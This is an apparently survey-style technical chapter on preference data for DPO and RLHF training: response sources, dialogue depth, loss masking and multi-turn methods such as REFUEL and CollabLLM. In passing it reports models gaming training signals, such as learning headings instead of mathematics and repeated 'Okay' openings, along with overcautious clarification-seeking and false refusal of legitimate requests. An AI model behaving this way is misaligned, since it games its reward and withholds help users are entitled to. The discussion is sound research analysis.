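Supervised fine-tuning made the model imitate its examples, while DPO made it exaggerate the differences between the two responses in each pair. This explains how pairs written by weaker models can improve a stronger one. However, DPO can also exaggerate a difference too far, as in a response with 81 headings.

The researchers conclude that chosen responses only have to be about as good as those of the model in training, and that beyond this point the gap matters more. This seems to conflict with Pan, Cai and colleagues' results, but the two teams measured different things. Pan, Cai and colleagues found that better chosen responses mostly improved scores on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares open-ended answers. On grade-school mathematics, the same change from the fourth-best to the best chosen response added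 only 1.1 points. The other team averaged over tests of chat and tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, where a better-written response may matter less.

Newer evidence suggests that using responses from just two models is risky. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) started with a dataset of responses from many models, ranked by an AI judge. They replaced all the responses with ones from just two models, one stronger and one weaker, and repeated this with several pairs of models, including the pair used in *Olmo 3*. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on each version. The original data raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the replacements lowered it by an average of 0.14 points. The original data also improved the average scores of all six other models tested, while response pairs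 from two Qwen3 models made half of them worse.

The researchers attribute this to habits that identify the model rather than the quality of its answer. If a habit appears in a share $p_c$ of the stronger model's responses and $p_r$ of the weaker model's, someone who looks only for that habit can pick the chosen response with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

For instance, if the stronger model uses headings in 80% of its mathematics answers and the weaker one in 30%, headings alone are enough to identify the chosen response 75% of the time. The policy can then lower its loss by learning to use headings rather than to do mathematics. More pairs from the same two models won't help, because the difference appears throughout the data. In a varied pool, a model that often uses headings will sometimes write the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one, so headings are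 a weaker predictor of which response was chosen.

Using more models without a judge recovered some of the lost performance for most of the policies tested. The remaining difference may come from the judge or from the choice of models. *Olmo 3* combined strong-weak pairs with pairs labelled by an AI judge, and Curci and colleagues describe the two as complementary. Their results are therefore a reason not to rely entirely on one pair of models, but they don't show that *Olmo 3*'s mixture was a mistake.

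### When are other models' responses good enough?

Whether DPO needs on-policy data depends largely on how much training the model has already had. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models on either their own responses or UltraFeedback's, which come from a range of other models. The same small reward model labelled both sets. The table gives the change in AlpacaEval 2 win rate, again adjusted for length:

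| Model | Other models' responses | Its own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8 billion parameters | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr, 7 billion, after supervised fine-tuning only | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr, second round, after training on other models' responses | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion | +0.2 | −1.6 |

Llama 3 Instruct, which had already been through extensive preference training, learned more from its own responses. Zephyr learned more from other models' responses at first, but more from its own in the next round. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer, and then high-quality responses close to what it can already write. The results for Phi-2 fit this pattern, but the changes are too small to be strong evidence.

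*InCo-DPO* (2025) found something similar. A Mistral base model did better when trained on responses from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model than on its own, but two instruction-tuned models did better with their own responses. This confirmation is only partly independent, because Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral and one of the instruction-tuned models was again Llama 3.

Which source of responses works better also depends on the task. In *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model did better on mathematics and coding prompts when trained on its own responses, by 5.7 and 7.0 points, and better on creative writing and personal recommendations when trained on other models' responses, by 2.9 and 3.3 points. This would make sense if a model can find correct solutions by trying several times but needs other models' responses to learn styles it wouldn't produce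 itself. Each category includes only some of AlpacaEval's prompts, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

Mixing a model's own (on-policy) responses with those of other models is often the safest choice. Li and Khashabi found that, for the same total number of pairs, equal parts of each beat either alone for both models they tested. One of them, the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3, had a win rate of 14.2% with other models' responses, 15.2% with its own and 20.6% with the mixture. Even a small share of on-policy responses can help. Pan, Cai and colleagues found that replacing 10% of their data with on-policy responses raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Replacing 20% brought no further improvement.

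Another model's responses can also work less well because that model is weaker. *CroCo* (2026) trained EuroLLM, a 9-billion-parameter multilingual model, on responses from a 3-billion-parameter model. This improved results by at most 1.7 points and often not at all, while training on EuroLLM's own responses improved results in 10 of 14 settings. *CroCo* concludes that the source of the responses mattered, not their quality. But the other model was much smaller, so the experiment doesn't rule out quality as an explanation.

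For RLHF, older comparisons and comparisons of other models' responses are still useful alongside new ones. Touvron and colleagues began with public datasets while they waited for their own annotations. They then kept the public data in the mixture because it didn't seem to harm the reward model, and they thought it might make over-optimization less likely.

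## How deep are the dialogues, and how are they turned into training examples?

Most preference comparisons come from short conversations. Dialogues in the best-known datasets average between one and about four turns, where a turn is one user message and the reply to it.

Touvron and colleagues counted turns in the early datasets and in Meta's own data for Llama 2. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) breaks its figures down by subject. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA reported the figure for HelpSteer2, and Chiang and colleagues reported the one for Chatbot Arena.

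| Preference data | Average turns per dialogue |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Summarize, OpenAI WebGPT, StackExchange, Stanford SHP | 1.0 |
| Chatbot Arena | 1.3 |
| HelpSteer2 | 2.8 |
| Anthropic Helpful, Anthropic Harmless | 3.0 |
| Meta's data for Llama 2 | 3.9 |
| Meta's data for Llama 3, overall | 3.8 |
| Llama 3, general English (82% of comparisons) | 4.1 |
| Llama 3, coding (7%) | 3.2 |
| Llama 3, other languages (5%) | 1.8 |
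| Llama 3, reasoning and tool use (6%) | 1.6 |

Dialogue depth and subject vary together in the Llama 3 data. If the model handles a long conversation about holiday plans better than a long one about algebra, the reason could be the depth of its preference data or the subject.

Supervised fine-tuning data can also contain long dialogues. Llama 3's fine-tuning examples average 4.7 turns overall, and those in general English average 6.3.

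### How long are real chats?

WildChat, a public log of about a million ChatGPT conversations, averages roughly 2.5 turns per conversation. Some of the prompts in *HelpSteer3-Preference* come from this log. HelpSteer2's prompts average 2.83 turns, and over 95% of them come from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users post their conversations. Anthropic's and Meta's paid annotators therefore held slightly longer conversations, on average, than ordinary users.

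Dialogue length varies widely in HelpSteer2. Only about 29% of its prompts have more than one turn, so those must average about seven turns for the overall mean to be 2.83. The standard deviation is 3.8, larger than the mean. Anthropic's conversations were probably more uniform, since Bai and colleagues say that each conversation typically supplied about four comparisons.

Neither log perfectly represents how people use chatbots. ShareGPT's users chose which conversations to post, and NVIDIA then balanced the prompts by topic and complexity. Both logs also date from ChatGPT's early years.

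### Four turns, four examples

Suppose an annotator asks how to remove a wasps' nest, then mentions an allergy, then asks what a pest controller costs, and finally asks how to stop the wasps coming back. At each turn the annotator compares two responses, and the conversation continues from the chosen one. Meta's developers split each such dialogue for Llama 3 into one example per turn:

| Example | Context | Responses compared |
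|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Two answers about the nest |
| 2 | The first turn | Two replies about the allergy |
| 3 | The first two turns | Two cost estimates |
| 4 | The first three turns | Two prevention plans |

If $u_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$ and $y^c_t$ is the chosen response, the prompt for that turn's comparison is

$$x_t = (u_1, y^c_1, \dots, u_{t-1}, y^c_{t-1}, u_t)$$

Each example then has the form that reward models and DPO require.

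The chosen answer about the nest appears in all four examples, once as a candidate and three times as context. The rejected answer appears only in the first, so the dataset doesn't show how the conversation would have continued from it.

Splitting also repeats a lot of text. If all turns are equally long, the examples from an $N$-turn dialogue contain $N(N+1)/2$ turns of text in total, counting only the chosen responses. That is 10 turns for a four-turn dialogue and 210 for a twenty-turn one.

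A turn can yield no comparisons or more than one. Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences, and Meta trained Llama 3 only on pairs in which the annotator had marked the chosen response as "better" or "significantly better". Meta's annotators also improved some of the chosen responses, which produced a ranking of three responses (edited, chosen, rejected) and therefore three pairs.

### Why developers mask the earlier turns

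The earlier turns stay in the model's input, but developers usually leave them out of the loss. This is called masking. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss is a sum over tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i m_i \log \pi(w_i \mid w_{<i})$$

Here $w_i$ is a token, $w_{<i}$ is all the text before it, and $m_i$ is 1 if the token counts towards the loss and 0 if it doesn't. Touvron and colleagues set the loss to zero on the user's words. The model needs the question about wasps as context for its answer, but the goal is not to train it to write that question.

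Lambert describes two common ways to treat the assistant's earlier replies. Developers can train only on the final reply, or they can train on every assistant reply and mask only the user's messages. If a developer splits a dialogue with four replies into four examples, one ending at each reply, and trains on every reply in each example, the first reply counts four times and the last only once. If the developer instead masks everything before the final reply in each example, each reply counts once.

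Masking also lets a developer use conversations that contain bad replies. A model fine-tuned on every reply in Anthropic's red-teaming conversations would learn to imitate the harmful ones. With masking, it can learn from a good final reply that follows harmful ones. *MusaCoder* (2026) uses the same method to train a model that writes code for graphics processors. Failed programs and error messages remain in the context, but only the final attempt counts towards the loss.

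In DPO, the earlier turns cancel out even without a mask. The log-probability of a whole transcript is the sum of two parts:

$$\log \pi(x, y) = \log \pi(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The chosen and rejected responses share the same context $x$. The DPO loss uses the difference between their log-probabilities, so $\log \pi(x)$ cancels, as does the reference model's corresponding term. Masking the context would still matter for any extra term applied only to the chosen response. Meta added such a term for Llama 3, with a weight of 0.2, to stop chosen responses from becoming less likely during training.

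Meta also masked special formatting tokens in the responses, including the marker that ends a reply. Both responses in a pair end with this marker, so DPO would raise its probability after one and lower it after the other. Meta found that training on these tokens could make the model repeat itself at the end of a reply or stop abruptly.

A standard reward model doesn't need a mask, because its loss depends only on the scores at the end of the two responses. The context still affects those scores. For example, a reply recommending insecticide powder should score lower if the user has already mentioned an allergy to wasp stings.

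### How long dialogues come to dominate

Suppose a dataset has 90 single-turn conversations and ten with twenty turns each. If annotators compare responses at every turn, the dataset contains 290 comparisons, and 200 of them (69%) come from the ten long conversations. Those ten may come from only a few people and cover few subjects, but they will influence the reward model more than the other 90 combined.

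The same effect changes the average length. The average conversation here has 2.9 turns, but the average comparison comes from a conversation with 14.1. In general, if conversation lengths have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average length weighted by comparisons is

$$\mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

With HelpSteer2's figures, this gives about 8 turns. If NVIDIA had collected a comparison at every turn, a typical comparison would have come from a much longer conversation than most users have.

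NVIDIA avoided this by asking annotators to judge only the last assistant turn, and did the same for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, so each conversation supplies one comparison, however long it is. The method also works with existing logs, while comparing responses at every turn requires a live model and a person to continue the conversation.

Judging only the last turn has its own drawbacks. An annotator may have to read seven turns to produce one label. Some of NVIDIA's conversations also became less natural, because the company replaced ChatGPT's replies but kept the users' messages. A user might have written "the third option sounds best" in response to a list from ChatGPT, while the replacement reply, which was the only one the annotators saw, might contain only two options.

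When people judge every turn, the same person usually writes the messages and chooses between the responses. Lambert asks whether this encourages sycophancy, since people may prefer responses that agree with what they just wrote. He also warns that splitting long conversations into many prompts can bias the training data if developers aren't careful.

Another option is to keep every comparison but divide its weight by the number of comparisons from the same conversation. OpenAI weighted rankings similarly for InstructGPT, so that a prompt with nine ranked responses counted no more than one with four.

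In the example above, equal weighting would cut the share of training weight on second and later turns from 66% to 9.5%. Judging only the last turn would cut it to 10%, all of it on turn twenty. A developer who wants to improve long conversations may therefore prefer to let them dominate the training weight, and find more people to write them.

### Two ways to average the turns

Meta's tables give an overall average of 1.6 turns for the preference data behind Llama 2 and 3.8 for Llama 3. The two totals aren't comparable, so they don't show that the conversations more than doubled in length.

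Suppose dataset $i$ has $c_i$ comparisons and an average of $t_i$ turns per dialogue. Weighting by comparisons gives

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i t_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

To weight by dialogues instead, we need the number of dialogues, which the tables don't give. If each turn supplies one comparison, dataset $i$ has $c_i / t_i$ dialogues, and the average is

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i c_i / t_i}$$

These are the results from the rows of Meta's two tables:

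| Data | Meta's printed total | Weighted by comparisons | Weighted by dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, all sources | 1.6 | 2.5 | about 1.7 |
| Llama 3 | 3.8 | 3.8 | about 3.5 |

The figures in the last two columns are calculated from the published tables; Meta doesn't report them. They suggest that Meta averaged over dialogues for Llama 2 and over comparisons for Llama 3. The match for Llama 2 isn't exact, possibly because some turns supplied no comparison or more than one.

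The average number of tokens per example in the Llama 2 table provides a further check. Weighting the rows by comparisons gives 591 tokens, close to the printed 595.7, while weighting them by dialogues gives about 489. The column headings are also consistent with this, since one is labeled "per dialogue" and the other "per example".

Even with the same method, the totals would not be directly comparable, because the Llama 2 total includes more than a million single-turn comparisons from public sources, while the Llama 3 table covers only data that Meta collected itself. Comparing only Meta's own sets is fairer. They average 3.9 turns for Llama 2 and 3.8 for Llama 3, so Meta's annotators held conversations of about the same length for both generations.

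Neither average measures how much context a typical comparison includes, because comparisons from the start of a long dialogue have little or none, but token counts give a rough estimate. In Meta's Llama 2 data, a user message and its response average 265.5 tokens together, and a full example averages 798.5, or about three turns. A typical comparison therefore has about two earlier turns as context. The same calculation for Anthropic's helpfulness data gives about 1.4 earlier turns.

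### Are reward models less accurate later in a conversation?

Bai and colleagues measured their reward models' accuracy at each turn on a large held-out test set. The models were somewhat more accurate on the first turn, and their accuracy was nearly constant after that.

This is reassuring about the reward model, since a longer history could have made the responses harder to judge. But only long conversations have an eighth turn, and the people who write them may choose different subjects or make clearer choices. The curve could therefore be flat even if the reward model gets worse with context, because the comparisons at later turns might be easier.

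Reward model accuracy is also a poor measure of the policy, because it can stay the same while both responses get worse. If neither response accounts for the user's allergy but one is better written, the reward model can still pick the one the annotator preferred. HelpSteer2 has slight evidence of such a decline. Its annotators rated responses as a little less helpful when the prompt had more turns, but the correlation was only −0.05, so the number of turns accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in ratings.

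Small mistakes can also add up over a conversation. If a policy has a 5% chance of contradicting itself at each turn, about 40% of its ten-turn conversations will contain at least one contradiction. This would happen even if the reward model were equally accurate at all ten turns.

Like the test, much of Anthropic's RLHF used existing conversations. Bai and colleagues took 137,000 prompts from their comparisons, and the policy wrote a single response to each. Other models had written the earlier replies in those prompts, so the policy never had to continue from its own replies. Bai and colleagues also added 369,000 prompts written by a language model. If, as seems likely, these were all opening messages, at most 27% of the RLHF prompts had any earlier turns.

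A policy's own replies can create conversation histories unlike those in the dataset. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a policy that often began its replies with "Okay". In training on single responses, this habit affects only the reply being scored, but when the policy continues its own conversation, the repeated openings also become part of the context the reward model uses to score every later reply.

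Scoring each turn separately can also miss whether the conversation achieved anything. A clarifying question about the wasps' nest may look less helpful than an immediate answer, even if it leads to better advice two turns later. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) addresses this problem by collecting preferences between whole conversations.

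## Does deeper preference data improve behaviour in long conversations?

Multi-turn preference data doesn't guarantee that a model will cope with long conversations. Meta's comparisons for Llama 2 came from dialogues averaging 3.9 turns, yet the chat model usually lost track of its first instruction by turn 4. Touvron and colleagues gave the model a persona or a hobby in the first message, then asked about it later with questions such as "What is your name?" These are the shares of correct answers before and after Meta applied a fix called Ghost Attention:

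| Turn | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 10% | 100% |
| 6 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 0% | 100% |

The multi-turn data may still have helped, since Meta didn't train a version on shorter dialogues for comparison. The annotators may rarely have given instructions that applied to a whole conversation. A typical comparison also had only about two earlier turns as context, whereas the fourth turn of a conversation has three turns before it.

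### Ghost Attention

Ghost Attention is a way of making fine-tuning data. Suppose the instruction is to answer in French. The developers take an existing dialogue, attach the instruction to every user message, and have the latest chat model reply to the last one. The model replies in French because the instruction is right next to that message. The developers then delete the instruction from every message except the first and fine-tune the model on the result, in which the French reply comes several turns after the only instruction to use French.

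The assistant's earlier replies come from the original dialogue, so they may still be in English. Meta masked all the earlier turns to avoid training the model to write them.

The instructions covered hobbies, languages and public figures, in random combinations. Meta used Llama 2-Chat to generate the lists of hobbies and figures, so that the instructions wouldn't refer to people the model had no information about. Meta shortened the instruction half of the time, for example to "Figure: Napoleon".

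A targeted set of examples, none containing a preference, fixed a problem that remained after training on Meta's multi-turn comparisons, but the test was narrow. It covered only hobbies and public figures, both of which were in the training instructions, and it checked whether the model could state an attribute rather than whether it acted on it. Touvron and colleagues also show examples of the model keeping to instructions it hadn't been trained on, such as always answering in haiku, without giving a success rate.

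### Win rates by number of turns

Meta also compared Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT on 1,917 single-turn and 2,256 multi-turn prompts. The largest Llama model won 36% of the comparisons and tied 31.5%. Its win rate did not consistently rise or fall with the number of turns.

A flat win rate could mean that both models handled long conversations well, or that both got worse at the same rate. The raters also judged only the final reply. Annotators had prepared the multi-turn prompts by chatting with ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat or both, so each model often had to continue from the other's replies. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well a model builds on its own replies. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that it would be more interesting to have models complete a task and to rate the whole experience.

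### Why more turns may not be enough

Developers usually split dialogues and train on one reply at a time, so longer dialogues mostly make the prompts longer. This training still differs from a live conversation in two ways.

One difference is that a deployed policy continues from its own earlier replies, not from those in a stored dialogue. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, call this covariate shift, a statistical term for training and testing on different distributions of inputs. The mismatch grows with depth. Suppose each of the policy's replies independently has a 10% chance of having some feature that the stored histories lack. The history will then contain at least one such reply 34% of the time by the fifth turn and 61% by the tenth.

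The other difference is the aim of training. The best immediate reply can lead to a worse conversation. Suppose a user says there is an insect nest in the loft and asks how to get rid of it. It's a wasps' nest 60% of the time and a honey bees' nest, which a beekeeper might collect, 40% of the time. The policy can give instructions for wasps straight away or first ask which insects they are. Here are some made-up scores for the whole conversation, with a small deduction for taking up the user's time with a question:

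| Reply | If wasps | If honey bees | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for wasps | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| A question, then the right instructions | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

An annotator who sees only the next reply will probably prefer instructions to a clarifying question, because the instructions are detailed and the question provides no help yet. Training on that choice makes clarifying questions rarer. Comparisons from later turns won't correct this, because they all continue from the instructions.

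Giving instructions immediately is sometimes better than asking first. If the chance of wasps is $p$, immediate instructions score $p + 0.2(1-p)$ on average, which is more than 0.9 when $p$ is above 87.5%. A policy that asks about every nest would also annoy users who have already made it clear that they have wasps.

To choose well, training needs an estimate of how the conversation will turn out. In reinforcement learning, this is the Q-value:

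$$Q(s, y) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{finished conversation}) \mid s, y\big]$$

Here $s$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is the next reply and $R$ is a score for the whole conversation. The expectation averages over the user's later messages and the policy's later replies. In the example, the Q-value is 0.68 for the instructions and 0.90 for the question.

### Preferences between whole conversations

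The researchers behind *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, most of them at Google, aimed for a policy whose finished conversations no other policy beats more than half of the time:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that the judge prefers a conversation held by $\pi$ to one held by $\pi'$. This is a Nash equilibrium, a term from game theory. The full objective also includes KL penalties.

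Their method is called multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO). The current policy holds two conversations from the same starting point, and a preference model estimates which one the judge would prefer. In its exact form, the method then changes the probability of each reply as follows:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid s) \;\propto\; \mu(y \mid s)^{\alpha\eta}\, \pi_t(y \mid s)^{1-\alpha\eta}\, e^{\eta Q(s,y)}$$

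Here $\mu$ is the starting model, $\alpha$ is the strength of the KL penalty and $\eta$ is the step size. $Q$ is now the probability that the finished conversation beats one from the current policy, minus the KL penalties. A reply becomes more likely if conversations that include it tend to win, even if it looks unhelpful by itself. For language models, the researchers approximated this rule with a standard reinforcement learning update.

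They tested it on a teacher model that talked to a simulated student. Some students preferred class discussions, for instance, and became anxious in lectures. Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the preference labels. The researchers compared MTPO with ordinary RLHF on single replies, where the judge had to consider each reply's likely effect on the whole conversation. They also tried RLHF with a reward model for whole conversations. Gemini Ultra preferred the whole-conversation methods to single-reply RLHF this often:

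| Method | 770-million-parameter teacher | 3-billion-parameter teacher |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF on whole conversations | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO, best version | 72.3% | 93–95% |

(The last figure is a range because the published win rates for the two sides add up to 102%.)

The researchers also tried labelling single replies by their consequences, continuing the conversation to the end from each of two replies and comparing the endings. In a separate evaluation with a smaller AI judge, RLHF on whole conversations still beat RLHF with these labels 59% of the time. They suggest that the labels became outdated as the policy changed during training, because the labels depended on how the original policy would have continued the conversation.

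These are large effects, but the teachers were small T5 models, the students were simulated, and Gemini Ultra both labelled the training data and judged the results in the table. The results therefore show that the training met the AI judge's standard, but they don't show that real students would learn more.

One judgement per conversation can still be informative. In another test, a model sold cars to a simulated customer and earned a reward based on the price. A model trained with MTPO on preferences alone scored 58.6, about the same as the 58.4 for one trained with standard reinforcement learning, which had access to the price.

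Whole-conversation labels would be expensive to collect from people. An annotator has to read two ten-turn conversations to produce one label, but can produce ten labels by judging every turn of one such conversation.

### Going back to an earlier turn

REFUEL, a method from Gao, Zhan and colleagues, addresses both the history and the aim of training. The policy talks to a simulated user for up to five turns. REFUEL then returns to a random turn, has the policy write a different reply, and continues the conversation to the end. A reward model scores both conversations. They are identical before the chosen turn, so the difference between their scores is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the difference between the two replies' Q-values.

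Training then minimises

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\pi_t(y \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi(y' \mid s)}{\pi_t(y' \mid s)}\right] - \big(R - R'\big)\right)^2$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are the two replies, $R$ and $R'$ are the scores of the finished conversations, and $\pi_t$ is the current policy. The term in square brackets resembles the one in the DPO loss, but REFUEL fits it to the size of the score difference and not just to which conversation was better.

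In the nest example, the question leads to a score 0.1 lower than the instructions if the insects are wasps and 0.7 higher if they are bees. On average, the question scores 0.22 higher. With $\eta = 5$, the target is to multiply the odds of the question relative to the instructions by $e^{5 \times 0.22} = e^{1.1} \approx 3$.

The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model with REFUEL, with REBEL, a single-reply method that uses the same kind of loss, and with two versions in between. GPT-4 compared each trained model's conversations with the starting model's on 500 test prompts, so a 50% win rate means no improvement.

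| Earlier turns in training | Replies trained | Win rate at turn 1 | Win rate at turn 5 | Average over five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the dataset | Last only | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| From the dataset | Any turn, scored by the final outcome | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| The policy's own | Last only | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| The policy's own | Any turn, scored by the final outcome (REFUEL) | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

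When trained only on the last reply to stored conversation histories, the model improved most on the first turn, but by the fifth it was no better than its starting model. REFUEL's advantage, by contrast, grew over the conversation. With 500 prompts, differences of three or four points may be due to chance, but the ten-point difference at turn 5 is less likely to be.

Gao, Zhan and colleagues say that training on the policy's own histories consistently beat training on stored ones, but their results are less consistent. Two versions with different histories both averaged 54.2%. With another algorithm, RLOO, training any turn on stored histories averaged 50.2%, while training only the last reply on the policy's own histories averaged 48.0%.

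The much larger 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model was far ahead of REFUEL at the first turn (70.4% to 55.2%) but slightly behind at the fifth (55.4% to 58.6%). REFUEL had trained with the same kind of simulated user as in the test, and that user was the 70-billion-parameter model itself, so the fifth-turn result doesn't show that REFUEL is better than the larger model in general.

A further test used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues, limited to five turns. The users' messages came from the dataset, and the policy wrote all the assistant's replies. REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons with its starting model, while the three versions of REBEL won between 78.6% and 80.2%. This advantage is small, but REFUEL also had less to gain here because the users' messages were fixed in advance. A clarifying question gets no answer in this setup, so training can't reward the question for leading to a better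 conversation.

### Simulating what comes next

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply by simulating the next few turns. GPT-4o-mini plays the user, and the resulting conversation gets the score

$$R = \text{task success} - \min(\lambda \times \text{tokens},\, 1) + \text{interactivity}$$

Task success measures how well the final answer matches a reference, such as whether a mathematics answer is correct. The middle term penalizes conversations that take a lot of reading and writing, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. An AI judge rates interactivity from 0 to 1. A reply's score is the average over its simulated continuations. For DPO, the researchers ranked candidate replies by this score to select the chosen and rejected responses, so they needed no human labels.

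In one example, a user asked for a function to split a text file into words and punctuation marks. One reply gave complete code straight away, but the code also removed common words, which the user hadn't asked for. Another reply asked about the details first. An AI judge preferred the code when rating only the immediate replies for helpfulness. When the researchers simulated two or three more turns, the reply that asked first scored much higher because it led to code that passed all the tests.

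Wu and colleagues also trained models with different rewards on a document-editing task. Models whose rewards included one to three simulated turns produced better documents, with less text and more interaction, than models rewarded on the immediate reply alone. The task and starting model were the same, so this is fairly direct evidence that simulating later turns in training helps.

The full method improved on both the original 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and the same model with a prompt encouraging it to ask questions:

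| Test | Original | Prompted to ask questions | CollabLLM with online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document editing, similarity to the target text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passes its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct answers to difficult mathematics problems | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The paper's main result is an 18.5% improvement in task performance over the prompted model. This figure is the average of the relative gains; the absolute gains are between 1.8 and 4 points. The mathematics test used only 200 problems, so a four-point gain would be eight more correct answers.

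The most useful evidence about long conversations comes from a study with real users. Wu and colleagues asked 201 crowdworkers to write a document over at least eight turns with one of the three assistants. Ratings of the original model fell between turns 6 and 9, whereas ratings of CollabLLM rose. CollabLLM's users were also more satisfied overall and took 10.4% less time than those with the original model. The study didn't include a model trained on immediate rewards, so some of the benefit could come from training on similar writing tasks rather than from rewards that account for later turns.

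CollabLLM also learned to ask for clarification too often. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the original model. But it directly answered only 72% of the unambiguous ones, down from 90%. Some crowdworkers complained that it asked for information they had already provided.

### Getting lost from the second message

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how well chat models perform when users reveal a task gradually. They took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks, on tasks such as coding, mathematics and summarization, and split each into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn.

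In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he will take to have 60. He gains a net 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that answers too early will calculate three hours and then have to correct itself.

Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, 15 models scored on average 39% lower when they received an instruction in pieces than when they received it all at once. Listing all the pieces in one message preserved 95% of the original score, so the rewording wasn't the main cause of the drop. The models did worse in conversation even though they could make several attempts, with the conversation ending as soon as one was correct.

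Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 37.5% lower in multi-turn conversations than in single-turn ones, although Meta's preference data for that generation averaged 3.8 turns. The other models' scores fell by between 34% and 50%. Multi-turn preference data didn't prevent the drop, but we can't tell whether it made the drop smaller without a version of the model trained on single-turn data.

Most of the loss was in reliability. Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times and found that scores near the top of each model's range fell by only 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Models often gave a full answer too early, filled in missing details with assumptions, and then relied on their own wrong answer even after the user supplied the correct information. The two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better, and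 they wrote longer replies, which tend to contain more assumptions.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers split 31 instructions into between two and eight pieces. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable with two pieces, and further splitting made little difference. This suggests that incomplete instructions are a bigger problem than conversation length. If so, training on even twenty-turn dialogues may not help much when each user message is a complete request, because the model gets little practice at revising an answer.

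Repeating information helps somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0% with the full instruction and 59.1% when the user revealed it gradually. Repeating all the earlier pieces in every message raised the lower score to 65.3%, and restating everything once at the end raised it to 76.6%. Ghost Attention uses the same kind of repetition, but only to create training examples, so the user doesn't have to repeat anything.

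The simulated users were simpler than real ones. The newest models tested, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from the first half of 2025, so the figures apply to that generation rather than to current models.

Safety behaviour can also weaken over many turns, which makes the later turns of harmlessness data important too.

### What about depth alone?

None of these experiments compares deep and shallow preference data with the same number of comparisons. Successive versions of Llama 2 can't show the effect of depth either, because the average depth of Meta's weekly batches stayed between 3.6 and 4.4 turns. The amount of data, the difficulty of the prompts and the model writing the responses all changed at the same time.

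The REFUEL experiment comes closest to testing this, but it varied who wrote the history and which replies the policy trained on, not dialogue depth. Conversations had up to five turns in every condition, and these changes raised the win rate at turn 5 from 48.4% to 58.6%. A developer who already has four-turn comparisons may therefore gain more by using the policy's own histories and scoring the outcome than by collecting longer dialogues. It is unclear whether four-turn comparisons are better than the same number of single-turn ones, and any benefit probably depends on whether the later turns require the model to use earlier ones.

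## What happens when helpful and harmless data are mixed?

A reward model trained on some helpfulness data and some harmlessness data can usually learn from both. The chat model is harder to train well because it often learns to refuse legitimate requests along with dangerous ones (false refusal). The content of the harmlessness data seems to affect false refusal more than the amount does.

### Varying the proportions

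Bai and colleagues tested mixtures ranging from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data, in steps of 10%. Every mixture had 42,000 comparisons, so only the proportions changed. They trained reward models of several sizes on each mixture and measured their accuracy on both kinds of data.

Reward models trained only on helpfulness data or only on harmlessness data did far worse than chance on the other kind. Models that had learned nothing relevant would have been right about half the time, so these had learned something that gives the wrong answer there. If someone asks how to get into a neighbour's locked car, for example, a reward model trained only on helpfulness will tend to score the coat-hanger method above a refusal. One trained only on harmlessness may score an apology above instructions for removing a wasps' nest.

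Some made-up numbers show how the proportions and the size of the model interact. Suppose the labels favour the more forthcoming response in 80% of helpfulness comparisons but only 25% of harmlessness comparisons. If harmlessness data makes up a share $h$ of the mixture, the labels favour the more forthcoming response in

$$0.8(1-h) + 0.25h = 0.8 - 0.55h$$

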